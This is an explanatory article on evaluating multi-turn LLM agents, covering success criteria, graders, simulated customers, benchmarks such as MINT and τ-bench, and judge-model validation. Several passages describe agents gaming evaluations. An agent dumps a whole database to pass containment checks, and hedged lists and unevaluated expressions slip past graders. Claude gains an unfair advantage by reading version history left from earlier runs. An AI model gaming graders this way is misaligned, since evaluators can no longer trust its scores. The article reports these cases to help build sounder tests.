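# Evaluating LLM agents on multi-turn interactive tasks: success criteria, accuracy and strategy diversity

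## What a multi-turn agent evaluation measures

A multi-turn agent evaluation tests a large language model (LLM) on a task that requires several steps. The model takes an action, such as running a search or editing a file, and uses the result to choose its next action. When the attempt ends, a program or a person decides whether it succeeded. Researchers and companies use these tests to compare systems that book flights, repair software, look things up on the web or move objects around a simulated house. They usually report the share of attempts that succeed as the main result.

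A single-turn test has one question, one reply and a rule for marking the reply. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes this as the main way of testing earlier language models. A multi-turn test has more parts, and its score depends on more than the model. A household chore can illustrate these parts.

### One chore from start to finish

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of text games set in simulated kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. One chore is "put a spraybottle in cabinet". The simulated room is the *environment*, which is whatever the agent acts on and gets observations from. Here it is a program that keeps a list of facts about the room, including where the agent is, where objects are and which doors are shut. When the agent takes a legal action, the program updates the list and describes the relevant part in a sentence.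 In other tests, the environment is a database, a code repository or the web.

The *agent* is the language model together with its *scaffold*, the software that lets it act over several turns. The scaffold supplies the model's prompts and tools, keeps a memory of earlier turns and decides when to stop. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and the scaffold can affect it a lot. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested one Google model, PaLM-540B, on 134 of these household games with two styles of prompt. The model's best result was 45% of games with worked examples that showed only actions, and 71% with examples that also showed written reasoning between the actions. Even within the second style, the result ranged from 48% to 71% depending on which worked examples went into the prompt.

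A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first instruction to end. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, recorded eight runs of a trained agent at the spray-bottle chore, and seven of them followed the same six actions. The agent went to the countertop and found no spray bottle, then went to the dresser and took one from there. It then went to the cabinet, opened it and put the bottle inside. If the agent had got an object's name wrong, the environment would have returned "Nothing happens" without explaining why.

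The *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of observations, reasoning and actions in a run. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) includes one for a similar task, putting a spray bottle on a toilet. The agent first lists where a spray bottle is likely to be, starting with the four cabinets. The first cabinet holds a cloth and some soap. The second is shut, so the agent opens it and finds a candle and the bottle. Without the written reasoning, a reader would see only the actions and would have to guess why the agent started with the cabinets.

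The last two parts are the *success criterion*, the rule that separates success from failure, and the *grader*, the code, model or person that applies it. In this chore, the agent succeeds if a spray bottle is in a cabinet before it runs out of steps, which Fu and colleagues limit to fifty. Any spray bottle and any cabinet will do, because the instruction names kinds of object, not particular ones. The grader can be a few lines of code that look up the answer in the environment's list of facts. It doesn't need to read what the agent wrote, and shouldn't rely on it, because the agent may be wrong about what it did. In an example from Anthropic, an agent ends by telling a customer that it has booked a flight, and the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

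### What changes when the model has to act

In a written exam every candidate gets the same paper. In the spray-bottle game an agent that walks to the countertop and an agent that walks to the toilet have different information after a single action, since each observation covers only the agent's present location and the effect of its last move. Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, write the agent's choice at step $t$ as

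$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, h_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the task, $h_{t-1}$ is the history of all earlier actions and observations, and $\pi$ is the agent's rule for turning these into a next action (the sign $\sim$ means that the choice involves chance). The history contains the agent's own past choices, so the tester cannot fix the inputs in advance. What the test picks up, beyond knowledge, is whether the agent looks in sensible places and notices when an action has had no effect. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, describe a web agent that fails on the second count. A page loads slowly, the agent carries on as though it had reached one person's profile while the browser still shows another's, and its next actions land on the wrong account.

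That example also shows how errors carry forward. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the simplest model of the process. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of getting through $t$ steps is then $p^t$. With $p = 0.99$ that comes to about 61% for 50 steps and 37% for 100. Setting $p^t$ equal to one half and solving for $t$ gives the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time:

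$$t = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

If steps succeed independently and any error fails the task, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of finishing one of about 693 steps. An improvement that would be barely noticeable on a test of single questions therefore lets the agent finish tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

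Real agents violate both assumptions, in opposite directions. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers from a supplied dictionary, a task that requires no planning, and altered the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. The larger that share, the worse the models did at turn 100. Earlier mistakes therefore made later ones more likely, although models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. But agents also recover from some errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using a second model to identify its errors. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, 96% of its trajectories contained at least one error. The agent later corrected about 19% of its erroneous steps, and a stronger model would presumably do better.

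The effect of an error also depends on the environment. A wasted trip to an empty countertop uses up one action out of fifty. Wang and colleagues list a failure in which a database agent deletes the backup before it has finished moving the data, and nothing the agent does afterward can repair that. The same carelessness can therefore lower scores by very different amounts on two benchmarks of equal length, so the number of steps alone may not explain a low score.

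Multi-turn tasks also tend to have more than one good solution. Fu and colleagues trained a second agent to vary the places it visits. In eight runs at the spray-bottle chore, it went straight to the toilet and found a bottle there three times, looked on the countertop before going to the toilet four times, and used the dresser once. All eight runs succeeded, as did all eight of the first agent's. A grader that compared each trajectory with one recorded route would have failed most of them even though they completed the task, so these tests usually grade the end state.

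Even then, a test's designers can overlook a possible solution. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy while solving a flight-booking problem from τ²-bench, and got the customer a better result than the designers had planned for. The grader marked the run as a failure. An airline might well agree with that grade, so the designers have to decide before the first run whether using a loophole counts as success.

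### Four families of task

The tasks fall roughly into four families. In *question answering*, the agent has to find facts and combine them. A typical question is which of two magazines appeared first. Yao and colleagues gave their agent three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. The agent searches for one magazine and reads that it started in 1844, then searches for the other and reads that it started in 1989, compares the dates and answers. In newer tests such as BrowseComp, the agent searches the open web for facts that are hard to find and easy to check.

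*Mathematics* becomes a multi-turn task once the agent has a tool, usually a Python interpreter. For example, to count the positive integers below 1,000 that are divisible by neither 5 nor 7, an agent can write a short program, run it and submit the output, 686. If the program crashes, the agent receives the error message as its next observation.

The spray-bottle chore and online shopping are both *decision-making* tasks, in which the agent must bring about a specified result. WebShop simulates a store with more than a million products. In one task, the agent must buy a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140, which involves searching, opening product pages and choosing options. A run succeeds only if the purchase meets every requirement.

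In *programming* tasks, the agent works on existing code. Anthropic describes an example task in which a program's login check accepts an empty password. The agent reads and edits the source files and runs the program's tests. The grader then runs its own tests to confirm that the program rejects an empty password. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with graders), takes its problems from bug reports on real Python projects. A solution passes if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others.

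Researchers began running one kind of agent across several of these families in 2022. Text games had already been used to test language-using programs, but work on getting models to reason in words had been mostly separate from work on getting them to act. Yao and colleagues combined the two in ReAct, a format in which the model writes thoughts between its actions. The thoughts don't change the environment, but they stay in the history, where the model can use them later. Yao and colleagues tested the format on question answering, fact checking, household games and shopping. The first broad benchmarks followed in 2023. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments, from a Linux terminal to a card game, with tasks that took an estimated 5 to 50 turns. It concluded that even GPT-4, the strongest model tested, was not yet a usable agent in practice. On MINT,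 which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) released a month later, Claude Instant scored lower than Claude 2 when each model had one turn (12% against 26%) but higher when each had five (46% against 40%). Those models are long out of date, but the reversal is still clear evidence that a single-turn score cannot substitute for a multi-turn one.

### Two agents, one chore

Suppose agents A and B each make eight attempts to put a spray bottle in a cabinet. Agent A succeeds six times. In three of those runs it goes straight to the toilet, takes a bottle from there and puts it in the cabinet. In two it checks the countertop before getting a bottle from the toilet, and in one it checks the countertop before getting a bottle from the dresser. Its other two runs end with no bottle in any cabinet. Agent B succeeds all eight times, always going from the countertop to the dresser to the cabinet. Agent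 B has the higher success rate, but agent A finds more ways to complete the task.

B has the higher accuracy, which is the share of runs that succeed. Accuracy alone is not enough to judge reliability, because, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, it does not distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. The first is easier to work with, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it. Agent A is of the second kind, at least on this task, which it completes in some runs and fails in others. How much this inconsistency matters depends on the use. If someone can check the results and keep a good one, the relevant metric is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. If customers rely on every run, it is pass^k, the chance that all $k$ succeed.

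Rabanser and colleagues also favour agents that take similar paths each time, because a changing sequence of actions is harder to audit, though they say this may matter less in open-ended creative work. B does better by that standard too.

Fu and colleagues argue that an agent with several distinct ways of doing a task is more likely to have one left when an object goes missing or a tool breaks. Agent A has taken bottles from two different places, and B from only one. A strategy diversity score, which reflects how many ways of solving a task an agent uses and how evenly it uses them, would therefore favour A. But we cannot tell from these runs how either agent would respond if its usual bottle were missing. B found a bottle on the dresser in all eight of its runs, so it never needed to look elsewhere. A may only have been choosing at random where to look first in its six successes, and might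 not switch to the dresser if the bottle by the toilet were gone. To find out, a tester would have to remove the bottle each agent usually finds and run both again.

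## Building the tasks and the interaction loop

The people who build a benchmark influence an agent's score by choosing the tasks, the tools, the number of turns and the feedback the agent gets after a mistake. MINT, which Wang and colleagues released in 2023, is a useful historical example because they measured how several of these choices affected the results.

### Where the tasks come from

Wang and colleagues built MINT from eight existing datasets, cutting their 29,307 tasks to 586, partly to reduce cost. With five turns each, the 7,405 questions in HotpotQA alone would have taken about 37,000 calls to the model. The cut also changed the mix of tasks. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, went from 13,985 tasks to 76, while all 134 simulated household chores from ALFWorld stayed in, rising from under 1% of the tasks to 23%. Every task counts equally toward MINT's overall score,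 so performance on these chores affects it a good deal.

They also wanted tasks that take several turns, so they ran GPT-3.5 on the collection and dropped the tasks it finished quickly. The main text puts the cutoff at two turns, while the appendix describes dropping only tasks that took fewer than two. They then sampled from the remaining tasks, keeping the proportion that GPT-3.5 had solved the same.

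Filtering out the tasks that one model solves in a single turn puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each solve 500 of 1,000 tasks in one turn, and 350 of those are the same tasks. If the tester drops every task A solved, A's one-turn score on the remaining 500 is zero, while B solves 150, or 30%, even though the two models did equally well on the full set. In practice A would score a little above zero, because models don't solve the same tasks every time.

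MINT's results fit this pattern. With one turn, GPT-3.5 solved only 2.7% of the tasks, far fewer than Claude Instant or Claude 2. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in ability. Starting near zero also helps explain why GPT-3.5 improved faster with extra turns than any other model tested. The filter is less likely to bias the comparison between Claude Instant and Claude 2, since neither was used to filter the tasks.

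*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that serve customers of a simulated shop or airline. Yao and colleagues used a model to help repair the tasks. They drafted instructions for each customer, had a GPT-4 Turbo agent try the task, read the trajectory and reworded anything ambiguous. They then ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined the ones that almost always failed. This catches many faulty tasks, but mainly those that cause problems for GPT-4 Turbo. Another model may misread wording that nobody noticed was ambiguous. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure introduces some bias.

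Other testers take tasks from people's jobs. GDPx has 206 tasks made with 14 specialist data suppliers (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). It covers fields where its makers expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design and law, and leaves out government and real estate. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, where she works. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its general index of AI capabilities. A high rank on one selection of tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model would do a particular employer's work.

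### Tools and turn limits

In each turn of MINT, the agent can write down its reasoning and must then either run Python code or propose a solution. For the chores, the code can call functions that, for example, move the agent to a piece of furniture or take an object from it. For mathematics and question answering, the code can call a function that searches Wikipedia. Programming tasks come with no extra functions, but the agent can run its code on some public tests before it submits.

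MINT's limit of five turns and τ-bench's limit of 30 actions can't be compared without knowing what each one counts. A turn in MINT can cover several actions, because one block of Python can contain several moves. GPT-4 used 2.9 turns per chore on average, although even a simple chore can take six actions. τ-bench counts every tool call and every message to the customer as one action.

Wang and colleagues tested most models under five separate limits, starting each run from scratch. During a run, the agent received messages stating how many turns and proposals it had left. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by each of four models.

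| Model | 1 turn | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns | 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant | 12.1 | 32.2 | 39.2 | 44.4 | 45.9 |
| Claude 2 | 26.4 | 35.5 | 36.0 | 39.8 | 39.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.7 | 16.9 | 24.1 | 31.7 | 36.2 |
| Llama 2 70B (chat version) | 4.3 | 14.3 | 15.7 | 16.6 | 17.9 |

GPT-4, which they tested only with five turns, solved 69.5%.

All four models gained most from the second turn. An agent with one turn has to answer immediately. With two, it can run code before answering, or answer twice. Claude Instant's 20-point rise therefore combines the benefits of tool use and a second guess. The maximum number of proposals stays at two from then on, so the gains in the later columns are a better measure of what extra tool use adds. Between two turns and five, GPT-3.5 gained 19 points and Claude 2 only 4.

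### Second attempts and feedback

When the agent's first proposal is wrong, MINT sends the message "Your answer is wrong" and lets it try once more. For an agent that knows nothing about a question with $m$ options, one guess succeeds with probability $1/m$. If it learns that the guess was wrong, it can rule that option out, and its chance over two guesses is

$$\frac{1}{m} + \frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{m-1} = \frac{2}{m}.$$

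With four options, a second guess doubles the score from 25% to 50% without any improvement in knowledge. Wang and colleagues removed questions with fewer than four options, on which guessing works even better. They don't penalise repeated guessing, though they say a better metric should.

The message also helps when there are no options to choose from, because it prompts the agent to look for a mistake when it would otherwise have stopped. Wang and colleagues had in mind a user who can't solve the problem but can recognise a bad result. That is realistic for a program that visibly fails, but less realistic for a calculation the user can't check, where MINT's score is probably too high.

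In a separate experiment, GPT-4 played a more helpful user and commented on the agent's work after each turn. GPT-3.5's success rate rose from 36.2% to 51.4%, with the largest gain on household chores (42% to 66%). Much of the gain depended on the quality of the comments. When another version of GPT-3.5 wrote them, the score fell by 10 points, and GPT-4 did no better with its own comments than without them. A score with feedback therefore reflects both the agent and its adviser, and a weak agent can score well because GPT-4 has told it what to do.

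Wang and colleagues also varied the form of the feedback. Telling GPT-3.5 only whether each step was good or bad raised its score by about 3 points, compared with 15 for written comments. Showing GPT-4 the reference solution before it commented made its advice more useful for programming, mathematics and question answering. But on the chores, GPT-3.5 scored 9 points lower with this advice than with no feedback. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 became confused when the agent's steps differed from the reference solution.

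People rated GPT-4's comments at least as helpful as human comments in 91% of comparisons, which supports using GPT-4 as an adviser. But a person writing advice for an annotation study may not behave much like a customer with a problem.

### Simulated users

In τ-bench, GPT-4 plays a customer whose cooperation the agent needs to finish the task. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent doesn't see these instructions, so it has to find out what she wants. It also has to look up the order and apply the shop's rules. The run ends when the simulated customer produces a stop marker. The grader then compares the database with the one correct end state and checks that the agent gave her both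 amounts.

An agent can fail a task because the simulated customer made a mistake. For *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), annotators looked for such mistakes in conversations where GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. In one, the agent asked for final confirmation before changing an order. The customer confirmed and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no turn left to make the change. In another, the customer should have asked for a human when a flight was unavailable, but agreed to look at other flights.

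The annotators found customer errors serious enough to prevent success in 13 of 100 airline conversations and 6 of 50 retail ones. At the retail rate of 12%, even a perfect agent would complete only about 88% of its runs. The effect is larger on pass^k, which requires every run to succeed. If the errors occurred independently, the perfect agent's pass^8 would be $0.88^8$, or about 36%. Errors probably cluster on tasks with complicated instructions, which would make the true figure higher, but a tester could still easily blame the agent for failures the customer caused.

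τ²-bench, by Barres and colleagues, adds a telecom domain in which the customer has tools as well as the agent. For example, the customer can switch off airplane mode on a simulated phone and read what the phone then shows. This leaves less for the model playing the customer to make up. Annotators found 8 errors of any kind in 50 telecom conversations, compared with 20 in 50 retail ones. They found 3 serious errors in telecom and 6 in retail, a difference too small to prove much.

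In another version of the telecom tasks, there was no customer, and the agent received a written description of the problem and controlled the phone itself. GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher in this version, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 25 points higher. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in guiding the customer through the repair.

Later work shows that an agent's score can depend substantially on which model plays the customer. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and tried seven models as the customer. The agent's mean score ranged from 64% to 80% across all tasks, and from 64% to 92% on the 50 airline tasks. With so few airline tasks, each run only once per customer model, differences of a few points mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a 28-point range.

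Customer errors can also make a task easier. Jain and Sandhu found that in 24% of the successful runs, the customer had broken its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. One customer opened by stating his name and phone number. In successful runs with customers like this, the agent made about one fewer tool call but received the same credit. A tester who checks only failed runs will miss these errors.

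Some newer benchmarks report lower error rates. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), where agents have to search a collection of documents, annotators found serious errors by the simulated customer in only 4 of 194 runs. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of agents that use apps on a person's behalf, reports that 4 of 312 simulated replies were wrong. Its GPT-5.5 agent's score still differed with the model playing the user, from 39% with GPT-4.1 to 45% with GPT-5.

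A simulated customer can make few errors and still not behave like a real one. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of their conversations. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8%. People wrote short messages more often than the models and were less polite. They were polite in 15% of their turns, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. The participants were paid and followed a script, so someone who has actually missed a flight would presumably be harder to deal with.

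One possible correction is to exclude failures that weren't the agent's fault. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) did this for τ²-bench. Excluding failures caused by the user or the environment raised the success rate from 61% to 75% with real people as customers, and from 40% to 53% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, as the customer. A gap of 22 points remained, perhaps because a poorly simulated customer also makes the agent's own mistakes more likely.

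Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the agents rank the same in both, the simulation is probably good enough for comparing them. Testers should always name the model that played the customer, since changing it can affect a score more than changing the agent.

### Resets and frozen websites

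Each run should start from the same state. If an agent cancels an order and the next run uses the same database, the second agent will find the order already canceled. In τ²-bench, each telecom task includes the function calls that set up its starting state, such as switching on airplane mode and loosening the SIM card, so a tester can recreate it exactly.

An incomplete reset can also raise scores. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations reports that in some internal tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history that earlier runs had left in a code repository. The safest approach is to start every run in a new copy of the environment and delete it afterward.

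Evaluators cannot reset live websites. Shops change their prices and publishers move their pages, so an agent may fail in June at a task it completed in March, and two agents tested a week apart may face different tasks. Tasks that change something on the site are worse, because every successful purchase on a real shopping site would place another order. A frozen copy avoids these problems, and Zhu, Jin and colleagues, in *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend frozen websites wherever possible.

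Tasks can be flawed even when they run on a frozen copy of a site. WebArena uses copies of a shop, a forum and other sites that testers host themselves. It scored 40 out of 100, the lowest of ten benchmarks, when Zhu and colleagues rated them on task validity (roughly, whether an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test). A small set of copied sites also can't test whether an agent can find an obscure fact among billions of pages. That requires the live web, and testers should save the pages each run visits so that, if an agent fails, someone can check whether the page had changed.

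### Checking that a task has a solution

An impossible task lowers every agent's score by the same amount, so the tester learns nothing from it. Barres and colleagues built an automatic check that the telecom tasks in τ²-bench can be solved. Each task has a set of functions that create the problem, a set that fixes it and a set that tests the result. In the example above, the fix is to switch off airplane mode and put the SIM card back, and the test is whether the phone has service. The check creates the problem, applies the fix and confirms that the test passes. It also confirms that the test fails until every part of the fix is in place, which rules out tasks that an agent could pass by completing only part of the fix.

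Because the check is automatic, small problems could be combined freely. Fifteen groups of problems gave 2,285 tasks, from which 114 were chosen with a balanced range of difficulty. The check proves that a solution exists, but not that an agent can reach it through a conversation with a confused or impatient customer.

When a task depends on written instructions, people still have to read the failed runs. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed retail runs in τ-bench and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then fixed. They attributed the other 36 to the agent.

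### How current benchmarks differ from MINT

Unlike MINT, most newer benchmarks don't give agents a second attempt. In BrowseComp, a question-answering test, an agent submits one answer and never learns whether it was right. In SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the agent can run tests while it works, but it submits one set of changes, and the tests that decide the result stay hidden until it has finished. Programming ability also needs its own score. In November 2026, Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx overall but judged it bad at software engineering.

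Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems departs further from MINT by using research problems that mathematicians had not solved when Epoch AI chose them. There is no reference solution, so a program has to check whether the agent's proposal meets the problem's conditions. Nobody can run the kind of solvability check that Barres and colleagues used, and a failure may mean only that the problem is very hard.

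τ²-bench, the decision-making example, replaces MINT's one-line verdict with a customer who has to be questioned and guided. Scores have risen quickly. In 2025, GPT-4.1 completed 34% of the telecom tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. By September 2026, Jain and Sandhu had GPT-5.5 completing 96.5%, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the customer. Of their seven simulated customers, this one kept to its instructions most often. With the same customer, GPT-5.5 completed 88% of the airline tasks and 89% of the retail tasks. It managed only 45% in a newer banking domain.

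## Grading answers in question answering and mathematics

After searching or calculating, an agent submits an answer, which the grader usually compares with the reference solution. The grader can accept a wrong answer (a *false pass*) or reject a correct one (a *false fail*). The grading method affects how often each error happens, and can change the score of the same runs by tens of points.

### Matching strings

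*Exact match* accepts an answer only if it is the same string as the reference solution, usually after converting both to lower case. One question in HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia page, has the reference solution "Pasek & Paul", so an agent that answers "Pasek and Paul" fails. False passes are rarer than false failures and come mostly from errors in the reference solution. For example, if the reference solution gives the wrong year, an agent that makes the same mistake passes.

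*Containment* accepts an answer if the reference solution appears somewhere inside it. If the reference solution is "Pasek & Paul", both "The songs are by Pasek & Paul" and "The songs are not by Pasek & Paul" pass. Some graders also accept an answer that appears inside the reference solution. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) used this two-way rule in a study of repeated runs on 200 HotpotQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 81.5% with it and 43.6% with exact match. The four models in the study ranked the same under both rules, but comparing one agent's exact-match score with another's containment score would be meaningless.

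Even the two-way rule, which accepts an answer if either string contains the other, rejects "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul" and "Kelly Osbourne" for "Kelly Lee Osbourne". Mehta examined 52 cases on hard questions where a model had behaved consistently and the grader had marked it wrong, and found that about 30% were correct answers in a different form. The rule is also far too loose, since applied literally it accepts "Paul", or even the single letter "a", for "Pasek & Paul".

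An agent can also pass a containment test by listing every candidate answer. Zhu and colleagues tried this on τ-bench, where some tasks require the reply to contain a particular piece of text, which can be as short as "4". An agent that output the whole database passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. But an agent that did nothing passed 38% and 6%, because on some tasks the correct outcome is to leave the database unchanged. Listing therefore added about 2 points on the airline tasks and 4 on the retail tasks.

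Zhu and colleagues also report that WebArena, the benchmark built on copies of websites, overstates performance by 5.2% because of problems in its string matching. In their more detailed results, they give a range of 1.4% to 5.2% and also attribute the error to a judge model that accepted empty replies on tasks with no answer, so the 5.2% is better read as the upper end of a combined effect. Elsewhere, WebArena's grader was too strict. *WebArena Verified*, a revision based on an audit of all 812 tasks, replaced containment checks with comparisons suited to the type of answer and cut false failures by about 11% for the agent tested.

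*Token F1* gives partial credit for shared words. Let $P$ be the share of the words in the agent's answer that also appear in the reference solution, and $R$ the share of the words in the reference solution that also appear in the answer. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

"Pasek and Paul" shares two of its three words with "Pasek & Paul", counting "&" as a word, so $P$, $R$ and $F_1$ are all $2/3$. (If the grader deletes punctuation first, $R$ rises to 1 and $F_1$ to 0.8.) The answer passes with a pass mark of 0.5, which Mehta used as an alternative to containment. But "12 March 1989" also scores $2/3$ against "12 March 1844", so a wrong year passes too. Raising the pass mark to 0.7 would fail both. A correct answer can also score zero, as "UK" does against "United Kingdom".

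Token F1 does resist long lists. If the reference solution is one word and the agent lists $n$ different words including the right one, then $P = 1/n$, $R = 1$ and

$$F_1 = \frac{2}{n+1}.$$

Listing twenty candidate answers scores less than 0.1, but listing two scores 0.67, so an agent can still hedge by giving its two best guesses. The simplest fix is to require one final answer in a separate field and fail any run that submits more than one when the question asks for one.

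### Comparing mathematical expressions

In mathematics, the same answer can be written in even more ways. *TinyV* (2025) gives examples of correct answers that rule-based graders can reject, such as $f(x)=2x$ when the reference solution includes spaces, or an interval ending in $\infty$ when the reference has $+\infty$.

A *symbolic equivalence* grader turns both answers into mathematical expressions and tests whether their difference simplifies to zero. It accepts $(x+1)^2$ for $x^2+2x+1$, which no string rule would. But equality is sometimes too weak a test. If the task is to calculate $17 \times 23$ and the agent replies "$17 \times 23$", it passes without having calculated anything. An agent asked to factorise $x^2-1$ can likewise pass by returning the expression unchanged.

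When a grader marks a correct answer wrong, it has usually failed to find or read the answer properly. It may look only for text after the word "Answer:", or may not recognise "$x = 3$ or $x = -3$" as the set $\{-3, 3\}$. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify, an open-source grader, can make mistakes on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers.

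Rule-based graders can reject a large share of correct answers. *General-Reasoner* (2025) took 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, and a rule-based grader built on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of them. A small model trained to grade accepted 78.7%. The rule-based grader would probably do better on mathematics alone, since the sample included physics, engineering and economics, and many of the answers were lists or phrases. Gemini must also have misjudged some of the answers.

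*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) likewise found that rule-based graders rarely pass a wrong answer but often fail a correct one. It therefore makes sense to grade every answer with rules first, then have a model check only the rejected ones. This takes less compute than having a model grade every answer, and it limits the model's mistakes to the answers the rules rejected.

### Judge models

A *judge model* is a language model that reads the question, the reference solution and the agent's answer, and returns a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect". It can recognise that "Pasek and Paul" and "Pasek & Paul" are the same duo, but it can also miss an error that a simple rule would catch. One WebArena task is to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference solution is 63 minutes. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the agent replied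 that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, and the judge accepted this answer even though the total is 53. The agent never wrote the total, so the judge had to add the two times itself, which may be why it missed the difference.

LLM judges do well when the answers are simple. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) used GPT-5 to grade mathematics problems and compared its verdicts with those of a rule-based grader on problems whose answers are whole numbers. The two agreed on 99.3% of 70,431 runs. When they disagreed, GPT-5 was more lenient 351 times and stricter 132 times. This is good evidence that the judge is reliable on whole-number answers, but the rule-based grader could extract an answer from only 74% of the runs on these problems. The comparison leaves out the other 26%, where a tester most needs the judge.

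According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges tend to accept too many wrong answers when they have no reference solution, and tend to reject correct answers missing from the reference when they rely on it alone. If a question has several correct answers, benchmark developers should list them all.

### Checking a judge against people

To validate a judge, a tester takes a sample of the agent's answers and has at least two people label each one independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. The judge then grades the same answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) did this for GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes, with these results:

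| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers. That sounds high, but a judge that passed everything would have agreed on 72%, since people accepted that many. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says "correct", then

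$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_e = 0.720 \times 0.621 + 0.280 \times 0.379 = 0.553$, so $\kappa = (0.883 - 0.553)/(1 - 0.553)$, or about 0.74, compared with zero for the judge that passes every answer.

A tester should report the judge's kappa next to the kappa for two people grading the same kind of answer, which was 0.88 in this study. Other studies found similar gaps between human-human and judge-human agreement. On Brazilian university entrance exams, *BLUEX v2* (2026) measured agreement of 0.82 between two people, and 0.69 and 0.64 between its judge and each of them. For 235 quiz answers in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the figures were 0.92 between people, and 0.81 and 0.73 with the judge. However, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 models and found that 27 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with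 one another (0.80).

Kappa doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* was too strict, mostly because it failed answers that were right but not specific enough. Its grades would have put accuracy at 62%, compared with 72% from human grading. The judge in *BLUEX v2* was too lenient. So a tester should also report the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of correct answers it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of wrong answers it fails. For the judge in *Beyond Case Law*, the table gives a sensitivity of $61.2/72.0 = 85\%$ and a specificity of $27.1/28.0 = 97\%$.

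With these two numbers, a tester can correct the score, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Call the sensitivity $q_1$, the specificity $q_0$ and the true accuracy $\theta$. The judge passes a share $p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$ of the answers, and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}.$$

If the judge above passed 50% of another agent's answers, the corrected accuracy would be about 57%. This assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate for both agents, which may be false. For example, an agent that writes terse answers will lose more points if the judge tends to mark vague answers wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises testers to justify using one set of error rates for several models, and to report confidence intervals. It warns that when two models are nearly tied,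 even a modest remaining bias can make the worse one look better.

### Answers that sway the judge

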